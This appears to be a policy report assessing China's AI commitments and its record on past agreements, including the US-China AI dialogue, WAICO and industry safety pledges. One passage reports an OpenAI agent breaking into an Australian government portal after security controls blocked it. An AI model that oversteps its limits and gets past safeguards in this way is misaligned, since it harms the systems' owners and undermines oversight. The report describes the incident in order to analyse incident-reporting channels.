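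China is also a party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which a group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so China has accepted its principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. States still disagreed in the 2025 talks about which weapons a new instrument should cover, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), an account of the talks from the arms research institute SIPRI.

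China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the group's description. Most states wanted to drop it, partly because the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. In September 2025, 42 states, not including China, said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument.

In June 2026 China published a document on global governance that, according to TRT World, called for preventing an AI arms race and keeping "meaningful human control over weapons systems". These aims are broader than the commitments China has accepted in the weapons talks. Until negotiators agree which systems this covers and what human control involves, China could claim to honour the phrase while building almost any weapon.

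### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Of its AI commitments, China has done the most to carry out its promise to found a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, and Xi announced its creation the next day. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that no country had formally announced membership before the signing.

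Eight more states had joined by early August, and the total reached 38 by November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan among the members, but not the United States or any European Union country. China appears to be the only member whose companies build frontier models.

Magliveras goes through the founding agreement article by article.

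| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes: AI for all, international cooperation, a narrower technology gap between countries, and a collective response to AI's risks |
| 3 | Civilian AI only. Functions include matching supply with demand, training, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source work |
| 5 to 7 | A Council that decides and a Secretariat. Decisions need consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of the members present and voting |
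| 9 | Annual contributions from members; the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and others |
| 10 | Membership open to any state, subject to the Council's approval |
| 15 | In force after three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal on at least one year's notice |

Members' clearest duty is to pay contributions. The Council will set each member's contribution using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may take account of a country's wealth. A state that leaves must still pay what it owes. The rest of the agreement mostly lists what the organisation will try to do, and a member could do very little and still not breach it.

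The agreement covers frontier risk only through the general aim in Article 2 of addressing risks together and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what a developer may train. SESEC lists the organisation's three work priorities as building AI capacity in poorer countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The organisation excludes military AI from its work, and a notice from the government of Kazakhstan, reproduced by Zakon.kz, also describes its purposes as exclusively civilian.

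Members could still use the organisation for safety, because Article 3 lets them coordinate governance rules and technical standards. For example, if China finishes its mandatory standard for AI agents, it could propose the standard's requirements on human intervention and emergency shutdown to 37 other governments. Magliveras thinks the organisation could issue binding principles without a new treaty. Such principles would mainly affect countries that use AI models. SESEC is unsure whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

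The agreement does not appear to be in force yet. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's text of the decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first state to ratify it and that work on setting up the organisation was continuing, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The agreement needs two more ratifications to take effect, and none seems to have followed by early December.

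The low threshold means that the organisation could start work soon but with very few members. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. With only three members, two would make a quorum and could decide everything. Magliveras warns that the organisation would then effectively be bilateral, and that some members might consider leaving if others were slow to join.

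The state newspaper *Economic Daily* (2026) presents China's ratification, less than four months after the signing, as proof of the country's sincerity. The speed is good evidence that Beijing can quickly turn a leader's announcement into a treaty when it wants to. It is weaker evidence about promises that require China to give something up, because here China gains a headquarters in Shanghai and a leading role among developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

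WAICO members have not had to choose China over the United States either. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica because it needs technology from both countries and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

At the July conference Xi also made numerical promises that outsiders can check. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, give 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, and develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If China spreads the training places evenly, about 1,000 people should have received one by July 2027. Because these promises are cheap and popular at home and abroad, failing to keep them would be a bad sign,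 but keeping them would provide little new evidence about China's willingness to restrain its own laboratories.

### What the companies promised

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They had approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but Zhipu was the only one to sign at the summit. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic commitments through CAICT's AI Industry Alliance. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 had not made such commitments before, so Zhipu seems to have signed both.

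| | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | Each company sets its own | None |
| If a model cannot stay below them | Do not develop or deploy it | No equivalent |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Be open about capabilities and limits |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Take appropriate safety measures |
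| Data and infrastructure security | Less detailed | More detailed |

Some of the wording in the Chinese text is identical to that in the Seoul text, which Singer thinks directly inspired it. He suggests the drafters left out thresholds because Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to seem to be overregulating the industry again.

The Seoul commitments go furthest on thresholds. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that a company has to identify what level of risk from a frontier model would be unacceptable and plan how to stay below it. Under the text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the company must also keep checking whether its safeguards are adequate and assign staff and money to carry out the plan. The company chooses the thresholds itself, so it could set them too high to matter. But once it publishes them, outsiders can compare them with what it releases.

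Zhipu did not publish such a framework by the Paris summit and does not seem to have published one since. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had one by the summit, but the French developer Mistral also missed the deadline. The Western frameworks are not especially durable. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

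Zhipu, now operating as Z.ai, has since shown some of the caution the commitments ask for, notably by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. But it has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had set one or whether GLM-5.3 crossed it.

The Industry Alliance commitments are even harder to break, because a signatory has to test for severe threats but can choose the tests and has no deadline for publishing the results. DeepSeek was not among the second round of signatories and faced no visible consequences. It later worked on reward hacking, but that work is not a plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

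MIIT's backing may eventually give the pledge more force than its wording does. Working groups in the same alliance produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer credits them with laying the foundation for the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules took effect about two to three years later. At a similar pace, the December 2024 commitments would become law in 2027. The agent standard now in preparation is the closest to such a rule so far, but the pledge also covers testing frontier models themselves.

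## The US-China talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Since 2024 China and the United States have reached a few understandings on AI, none of which limits what a laboratory may build or release. They have agreed to hold talks, to set up a channel for incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, they have also agreed that humans must take part in other military decisions. The best documented of these understandings appears in two nearly identical public texts, while at least one has no written record.

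| Meeting | Who led on AI | Written record | Substance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Separate statements | Views on AI risks and global governance | No second round |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Separate readouts | Human control over nuclear use | A new US administration two months later |
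| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Chinese announcement only | A government dialogue on AI | Talks in New York in September |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks between Bessent and He Lifeng | Two nearly matching texts | A dialogue and an incident channel | A second round due in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Chinese readout, with nothing on military AI | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | No published text |

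### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva talks grew out of Biden and Xi's 2023 meeting in San Francisco. *世界周刊丨中美AI“拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, says the delegations discussed the risks of AI and its global governance.

The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, although the ministry's arms control department normally coordinates AI. Asia Society thinks a government's choice of office shows how it sees the problem. On that reasoning, Beijing treated the Geneva talks mainly as part of managing its relations with Washington.

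Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CCTV, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear principle is clear but narrow, because it does not stop either country from using AI to detect an attack, choose targets or advise the leader who decides.

Because each government published the principle in its own readout, other states can quote it back to either of them. But a readout is unsigned and creates no office to maintain the commitment, so a new president can ignore it without withdrawing from anything. There is no public sign that either government has abandoned the principle, but this is weak evidence of reliability because neither had a reason to let a machine launch nuclear weapons and outsiders could not easily detect a breach.

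The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's post both ended after the change of administration in January 2025. Asia Society blames the channel's staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists ran it without the support of an expert agency. This is only part of the explanation, since the Trump administration also quickly removed the new head of its own AI testing centre, which suggests that technical expertise would not necessarily have protected the channel.

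### Beijing, May 2026

According to the Chinese side, Xi and Trump agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. Washington had not issued a parallel statement by the time Asia Society published its analysis in July.

Asia Society interprets the silence as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. The White House may also have wanted to avoid a public commitment while it was debating domestically how to oversee frontier models. Either way, the one-sided announcement left the United States freer than China to drop the idea, because the United States had issued no text of its own to contradict.

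The dialogue went ahead anyway, about four months later. So the promise, though made in the weakest written form, held in the short run because both governments still wanted the talks.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They mostly discussed trade.

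Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI and named He and Bessent as its leads, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The foreign ministry had also called the Geneva meeting, held 28 months before the new talks, the first round of a dialogue, so the count restarted under a different ministry.

Xi and Trump met at the White House on the same day. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that he called for humans to keep control of AI and for joint work against its misuse. In this Chinese account, Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. The Straits Times reported that Trump also said publicly that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American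 leadership.

The White House published its list of outcomes late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists' passages on AI.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | Established | Agreement to establish it |
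| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. Neither the Chinese text nor the Chinese readout in November used it. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason for caution when American officials say China has agreed to something that China has not put in writing.

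The American name could also cause trouble, because most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A future administration that returned to that meaning could argue that the channel did not cover a present-day agent that had broken into a power company.

Parallel texts are still the most durable form the two governments have used for AI. Each has publicly committed to the same two things, and because they named a month, outsiders can check whether they kept to it. Neither text creates a secretariat or sets out a procedure. The two governments planned something firmer for their armed forces, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

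Some people on the Chinese side wanted the next round to settle the details. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. One of them said that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian suggested three subjects:

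- a shared way of grading AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report
- a wider discussion in which China takes full part and more countries have a say

The second item goes well beyond the September texts because it would create consequences for staying silent. A media account cannot commit the Chinese government, but the list makes it less likely that Beijing wanted the channel to stay vague.

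### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent also wanted the dialogue to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, The Straits Times reported of his speech on 10 November. His proposal to share test methods may be difficult to carry out. Under a June executive order, US agencies are building a benchmark to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. The benchmark will be classified, according to Asia Society, so American officials could hardly share it with China.

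Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Neither account mentions weapons or the armed forces.

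Bessent disclosed the military understanding to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him at length. He described the agreement in three ways in a single interview, and each would cover something different.

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision in which AI plays a part, including routine ones |
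| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions only, but from start to finish |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The decision to begin a large operation, but not what happens afterwards |

A drone that chose its own target would breach the agreement under the first version, but not under the third if a person had ordered the operation. Officials in either country could choose the version that suited the weapons their country already had.

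The word "involved" is just as loose. CCTV retells a CNN report about an American naval patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence report and discovered that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Humans were involved throughout, and the mistake still almost led to a boarding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

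Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimal safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

Xi may well have agreed to something like what Bessent described. Such an agreement would fit the Lima principle and China's public support for human control over weapons. But an oral understanding reported by only one side is the least durable form of agreement. China could deny it without contradicting its own readout, a new Treasury secretary could describe it differently, and Chinese officers would have no published text to follow. To make it last, the two governments could begin by putting the same sentence in both readouts, as Biden and Xi did for nuclear weapons.

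### The November round and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the second round of the AI dialogue took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report from shortly after the summit, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks. No other outlet seems to have reported that date, which was awkward for an American delegation because it was the day after Thanksgiving. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin above Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

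Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting by early December. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the round, or counted their talks around the Shenzhen summit as the round. If they postponed it, they missed the only deadline in the September texts. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself, but the Geneva talks also ended without anyone announcing it.

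He Lifeng remains the only Chinese official whom Beijing has publicly named as leading the dialogue.

Reports conflict on whether the incident channel is already running. Kevin Rudd, the president of Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was. More than a month later, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a summit preview by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, said that Trump and Xi would try to make progress on the idea in Shenzhen.

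The later statements are more convincing. Officials may already know whom to call, which could be what Rudd meant, but nobody has published a contact point, a list of incidents to report or an example of the channel in use. Berkowitz found it unclear how serious an incident would have to be. Stephen Wu, an investor AFP interviewed, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the channel.

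The two governments have a recent case to practise on. In June an OpenAI agent looking for medical data broke into an Australian government portal after security controls had blocked it, according to CCTV. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. Christopher LaRoche, whom AFP quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. For the channel to help, the government that received the message would have to believe it, and the government that sent it would have to learn of the incident from the company in time. (Neither government has explained how a report would travel from a company to the channel.)

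### Who can commit China

He Lifeng, a Politburo member with allies in the NDRC, ranks far above the foreign ministry department that led the Geneva talks. He can keep the talks going and take a proposal to the top leadership, but he does not oversee the internet regulator, the security ministries or the army.

Asia Society points out that neither the commerce ministry nor the foreign ministry can make those bodies comply. The people who would have to carry out a promise may therefore never meet the Americans who asked for it.

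| Promise | Who would have to act in China | Known role in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep holding the dialogue | He Lifeng and the commerce ministry | Led it in September |
| Report a serious incident | The CAC, the industry ministry or the security ministries, depending on the case | None announced for these agencies |
| Hold back a dangerous model | The CAC, the NDRC or, for exports, the commerce ministry | Only the commerce ministry is visibly involved |
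| Keep humans in military decisions | The Central Military Commission | Xi, its chairman, met Trump |

Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could connect some of these offices, because he holds positions in both the National Security Commission and the Party commission above the CAC. Xinhua lists him among the attendees at the White House talks in September, along with He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi. Cai often accompanies Xi, so his presence may mean little for AI, but at least one senior official with influence over the CAC heard what Xi said.

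Xi, who stands behind the military understanding, commands the armed forces and could turn his words into an order the same day. But the understanding has no text, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has done so. The wording of the September promises is public, but nobody has named the Chinese agencies that would carry out most of the work.

Asia Society is watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese delegation, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side. Zeng runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. If someone from the CAC or the Ministry of State Security joined, that would reveal more about whether China could act on an incident report.

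Running the AI dialogue through the trade talks gives AI a senior sponsor on each side and a regular place on the agenda, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, either government could suspend the AI talks along with the rest.

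### American changes of course

China has its own reasons to doubt American promises, most clearly because the United States set up the Geneva channel under one president and let it lapse under the next. The present dialogue depends heavily on Bessent, who leads on relations with China. His department does not usually have a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that will want to be involved. When he leaves office, the dialogue could lose its main American sponsor.

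Trump's position also changed within a week in November. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimal safeguards, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. VOA reported that at the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. These statements could be consistent if the rules he favoured were national, not international. Even so, a Chinese official could not learn much about future American policy from them.

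On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint reports that the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent has said openly that the two countries will compete and cooperate at the same time. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Beijing did not call off the summit, which suggests the talks can survive at least some friction over chips.

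### A slowdown and the copying of models

The talks have avoided slowing AI development as a topic. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI development and argued that this would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.

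Both governments softened their language before the Washington summit, but neither accepted a limit. Xi's calls for human control are compatible with building more powerful models as fast as possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control-style treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An American negotiator who asked for a slowdown would be asking Beijing to reverse a public position, and might not have Trump's support.

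The dispute over copying is more immediate. American laboratories have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Asia Society says hacking is a particularly sensitive subject for the talks, partly because of complaints about distillation, Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure, and intellectual property theft.

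This dispute makes even technical cooperation look suspicious. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

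Both governments worry about hacking, but it is a difficult place to begin because each would have to discuss abilities that its own intelligence services use. Asia Society thinks that biological, nuclear and radiological misuse may be easier to discuss, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. The US Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, and China's safety framework lists the same dangers. The two sides could compare which answers they consider dangerous without giving each other access to a model.

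## How China has kept earlier agreements on trade, hacking, ozone and arms

China has kept some costly promises, mostly where outsiders could measure the result and Beijing had its own reasons to comply. It lifted export restrictions on rare earths after losing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and it stopped most illegal production of an ozone-destroying gas that scientists had traced to two of its provinces. But it bought only 57 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, and Chinese hackers were stealing company secrets again within about three years of Xi's pledge against such theft.

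### The Phase One trade deal

Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy at least US$200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of US$502.4 billion. In *US-China phase one tracker* (2021), Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre, followed the purchases month by month using Chinese customs data and US export data.

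China bought US$288.8 billion of US exports over the two years, US$13.6 billion less than if trade had stayed at its 2017 level. It therefore bought none of the extra US$200 billion it had promised to buy (Bown 2022, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*).

| Part of the deal | Share of the promised purchases made |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
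| – cars | 39% |
| – aircraft, engines and parts | 18% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |
| All | 57% |

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts the shortfall at 57 percent. That seems to be the share that was met, since Bown found a shortfall of about 43 percent.

Much of the failure had little to do with what China intended. The pandemic cut tourism and business travel by 90 percent in 2020. Regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and carmakers had moved production for Chinese buyers out of the United States to escape tariffs. American energy companies reportedly told the Trump administration in January 2020 that they could not produce enough to meet the target. Both governments also kept most of their tariffs. Bown sees some bad faith on both sides in signing a deal with such unrealistic targets.

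The pandemic is a weaker excuse for the shortfall in goods. China's goods imports worldwide were flat in 2020 and rose 31 percent in 2021, so Chinese buyers were spending, but on goods from other countries. The Congressional Research Service says Beijing was deliberately diversifying its suppliers of food and energy. China's leaders could have ordered state companies to buy more American goods but mostly chose not to.

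The deal also contained promises about conduct, which are harder to measure. China agreed to protect trade secrets better and to stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology, though it denied ever having pressed them. In October 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's compliance (USTR, 2025). Its filing, as reported by Supply Chain Dive, says China appears to have broken its commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. MOFCOM replied that China had met its obligations on schedule and that American export controls had violated the spirit of the deal, according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*.

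The agreement's own procedure for such disputes gives the two sides 90 days to settle, after which either may take proportionate action. Baker Botts (2025) noted that the American notice opening the investigation did not mention this procedure. The investigation was still open in March 2026, more than four years after the purchasing period ended.

### Soybeans and other farm goods, 2025 to 2026

After the two countries' leaders met in October 2025, the White House announced that China would buy at least 12 million tons of American soybeans by the end of the year. It later moved the deadline to February. China reached the target in January, according to Gu and Cang's *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge*. Reuters' *China hits 12 million ton US soybean target pledged in trade truce* (2026) reports that the only buyers were the state stockpiler Sinograin and the state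 trader COFCO, because private Chinese companies preferred cheaper beans from Brazil and Argentina. Much of the crop probably went into state reserves. By November 2026, China had nearly met its 2026 target of 25 million tons.

The other farm pledge has gone worse. In May 2026 the White House announced that China would buy US$17 billion a year of other American farm goods, with a smaller, prorated target for 2026. From January to September China bought US$7.2 billion of these goods, the least for those months since 2019, according to Reuters' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny*. It is unclear whether China is in breach, since Washington has not said when the period for counting purchases began. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, summarising Bloomberg, reports that Beijing never formally confirmed the pledge. In early November China said that further purchases depended on tariff cuts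 agreed in September, according to Good's (2026) *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*.

Yang (2025) argues that American concessions to China tend to be visible and measurable, while Chinese pledges are vague and hard to monitor. The US$17 billion pledge fits this description, but the soybean pledge specified a product, a quantity and a date, and two state companies could carry it out at a loss if Beijing told them to.

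### Compliance with WTO rulings

China joined the WTO in 2001. When another member complains about a Chinese measure, a panel of experts decides whether it breaks the rules. If China loses and does not comply, the member that complained can ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs. No international understanding on AI provides for a neutral finding or a penalty.

Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, counts 34 matters in which other WTO members had challenged China by October 2021. Of the 27 that were complete, 15 ended in a settlement and 12 in a ruling that China had to carry out. Zhou finds only one major failure to comply. China would not give up state control over film imports, and instead agreed to let in more American films. Excluding cases about anti-dumping and similar duties, Zhou rates China's record as better than those of the other main users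 of the system. Blustein (2017), in *China Inc. in the WTO Dock*, agrees that Beijing generally complies when it loses.

Some of the changes were substantial. China abolished export subsidies across many industries and ended the state's monopoly on importing books and recordings. After a 2019 ruling on its grain import quotas, it began to comply and its imports rose. In 2020 and 2021, its purchases from countries other than the United States were roughly 350 percent above the 2017 level for corn and 200 percent above it for wheat. Bown cites the ruling as a reason for the increase.

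Webster (2013), in *Paper Compliance*, accepts that China has a strong record of changing its laws but argues that new laws do not guarantee new conduct. Zhou's own evidence gives this objection some force:

- **Delay.** Litigated cases took three years or more, apart from those on anti-dumping and similar duties, where the duties themselves could stay in place even longer. China kept its discriminatory charges on foreign car parts for about three and a half years of proceedings, by the end of which its car industry was the second largest in the world. The WTO does not require compensation for the period before a ruling takes effect.
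- **Repetition.** China removed its illegal export restrictions on rare earths in 2015. A year later, the United States and the European Union had to challenge similar restrictions on other raw materials, which China then quickly removed.
- **Informal measures.** In 2020 officials reportedly told state-owned importers to stop taking Australian coal. They published no order that Australia could easily challenge.

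Zhou adds that the United States and the European Union also delay compliance and repeat violations, and that they face more complaints than China does. Even so, the rare earths case suggests that China's compliance with a ruling may not have a lasting effect. A decade after it gave up export quotas, Beijing was restricting the same minerals through export licences, which it justifies on national security grounds. It had obeyed the ruling but kept the leverage that the ruling was meant to remove.

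Zhou also finds that most of the changes suited China's own plans for reform. Ending the restrictions on raw materials, for example, fitted its industrial strategy. The leadership used outside pressure to overrule some domestic interests, but it was unwilling to do this over film censorship, which it protected.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, which both countries practise. The two governments also set up regular talks and planned a hotline on cybercrime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

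Nobody could inspect for compliance, so the best evidence came from security companies that investigate computer intrusions. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The number of active intrusions peaked at more than 70 in September 2013, then fell to about 10 just before the pledge and about 5 by the spring of 2016.

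More than nine-tenths of that fall therefore came before Xi's pledge. FireEye describes the pledge as one point in a change already under way. It also found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge, although it did not always see them steal data and could not always tell commercial theft from military spying.

Observers explained the fall in several ways:

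| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Intrusions began to fall after the US indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and fell sharply in July 2015 as Washington prepared sanctions | Army reform and the anti-corruption campaign took place in the same period |
| Army reform and the campaign against corruption | Some military hackers seem to have sold their services to state companies on the side | Does not explain the sharp drop just before Xi's visit |
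| Better concealment | Chinese groups had been careless and easy to detect | Hard to test, since successful concealment leaves no trace |
| Transfer to the intelligence services | American officials told Sanger (2016) that much of the army's hacking had moved there | Explains who was hacking more than how much |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* credits American pressure for the decline. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), James Lewis of CSIS said China was keeping the agreement only because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. These explanations are compatible, because Xi had a domestic reason to stop officers from hacking for private gain, and the threat of sanctions gave him a reason to act before his visit.

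The improvement did not last. According to Tax Notes, the US Trade Representative reported in late 2018 that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated, with a noticeable increase since 2017. In the same report, the Trade Representative said the theft had been growing for five years, which is hard to reconcile with the fall FireEye measured. The claim of an increase since 2017 has better support. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two hackers, alleging that they had worked with a bureau of the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the allegation.

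The accused were working with a state ministry, so local evasion probably doesn't explain the thefts. Either the leadership approved of them or it no longer cared enough to prevent them. By then the trade war had begun, and Beijing had less to gain from pleasing Washington. Since 2023, US officials have disclosed more recent Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks and power systems. These fall largely outside the 2015 pledge because they appear to be meant for espionage and preparation for conflict.

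### The banned gas CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, with minor exceptions. China reported ending production before that deadline.

Scientists discovered the violation by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere. Its concentration should have fallen steadily as the old gas broke down, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and that at least part of the increase came from eastern Asia.

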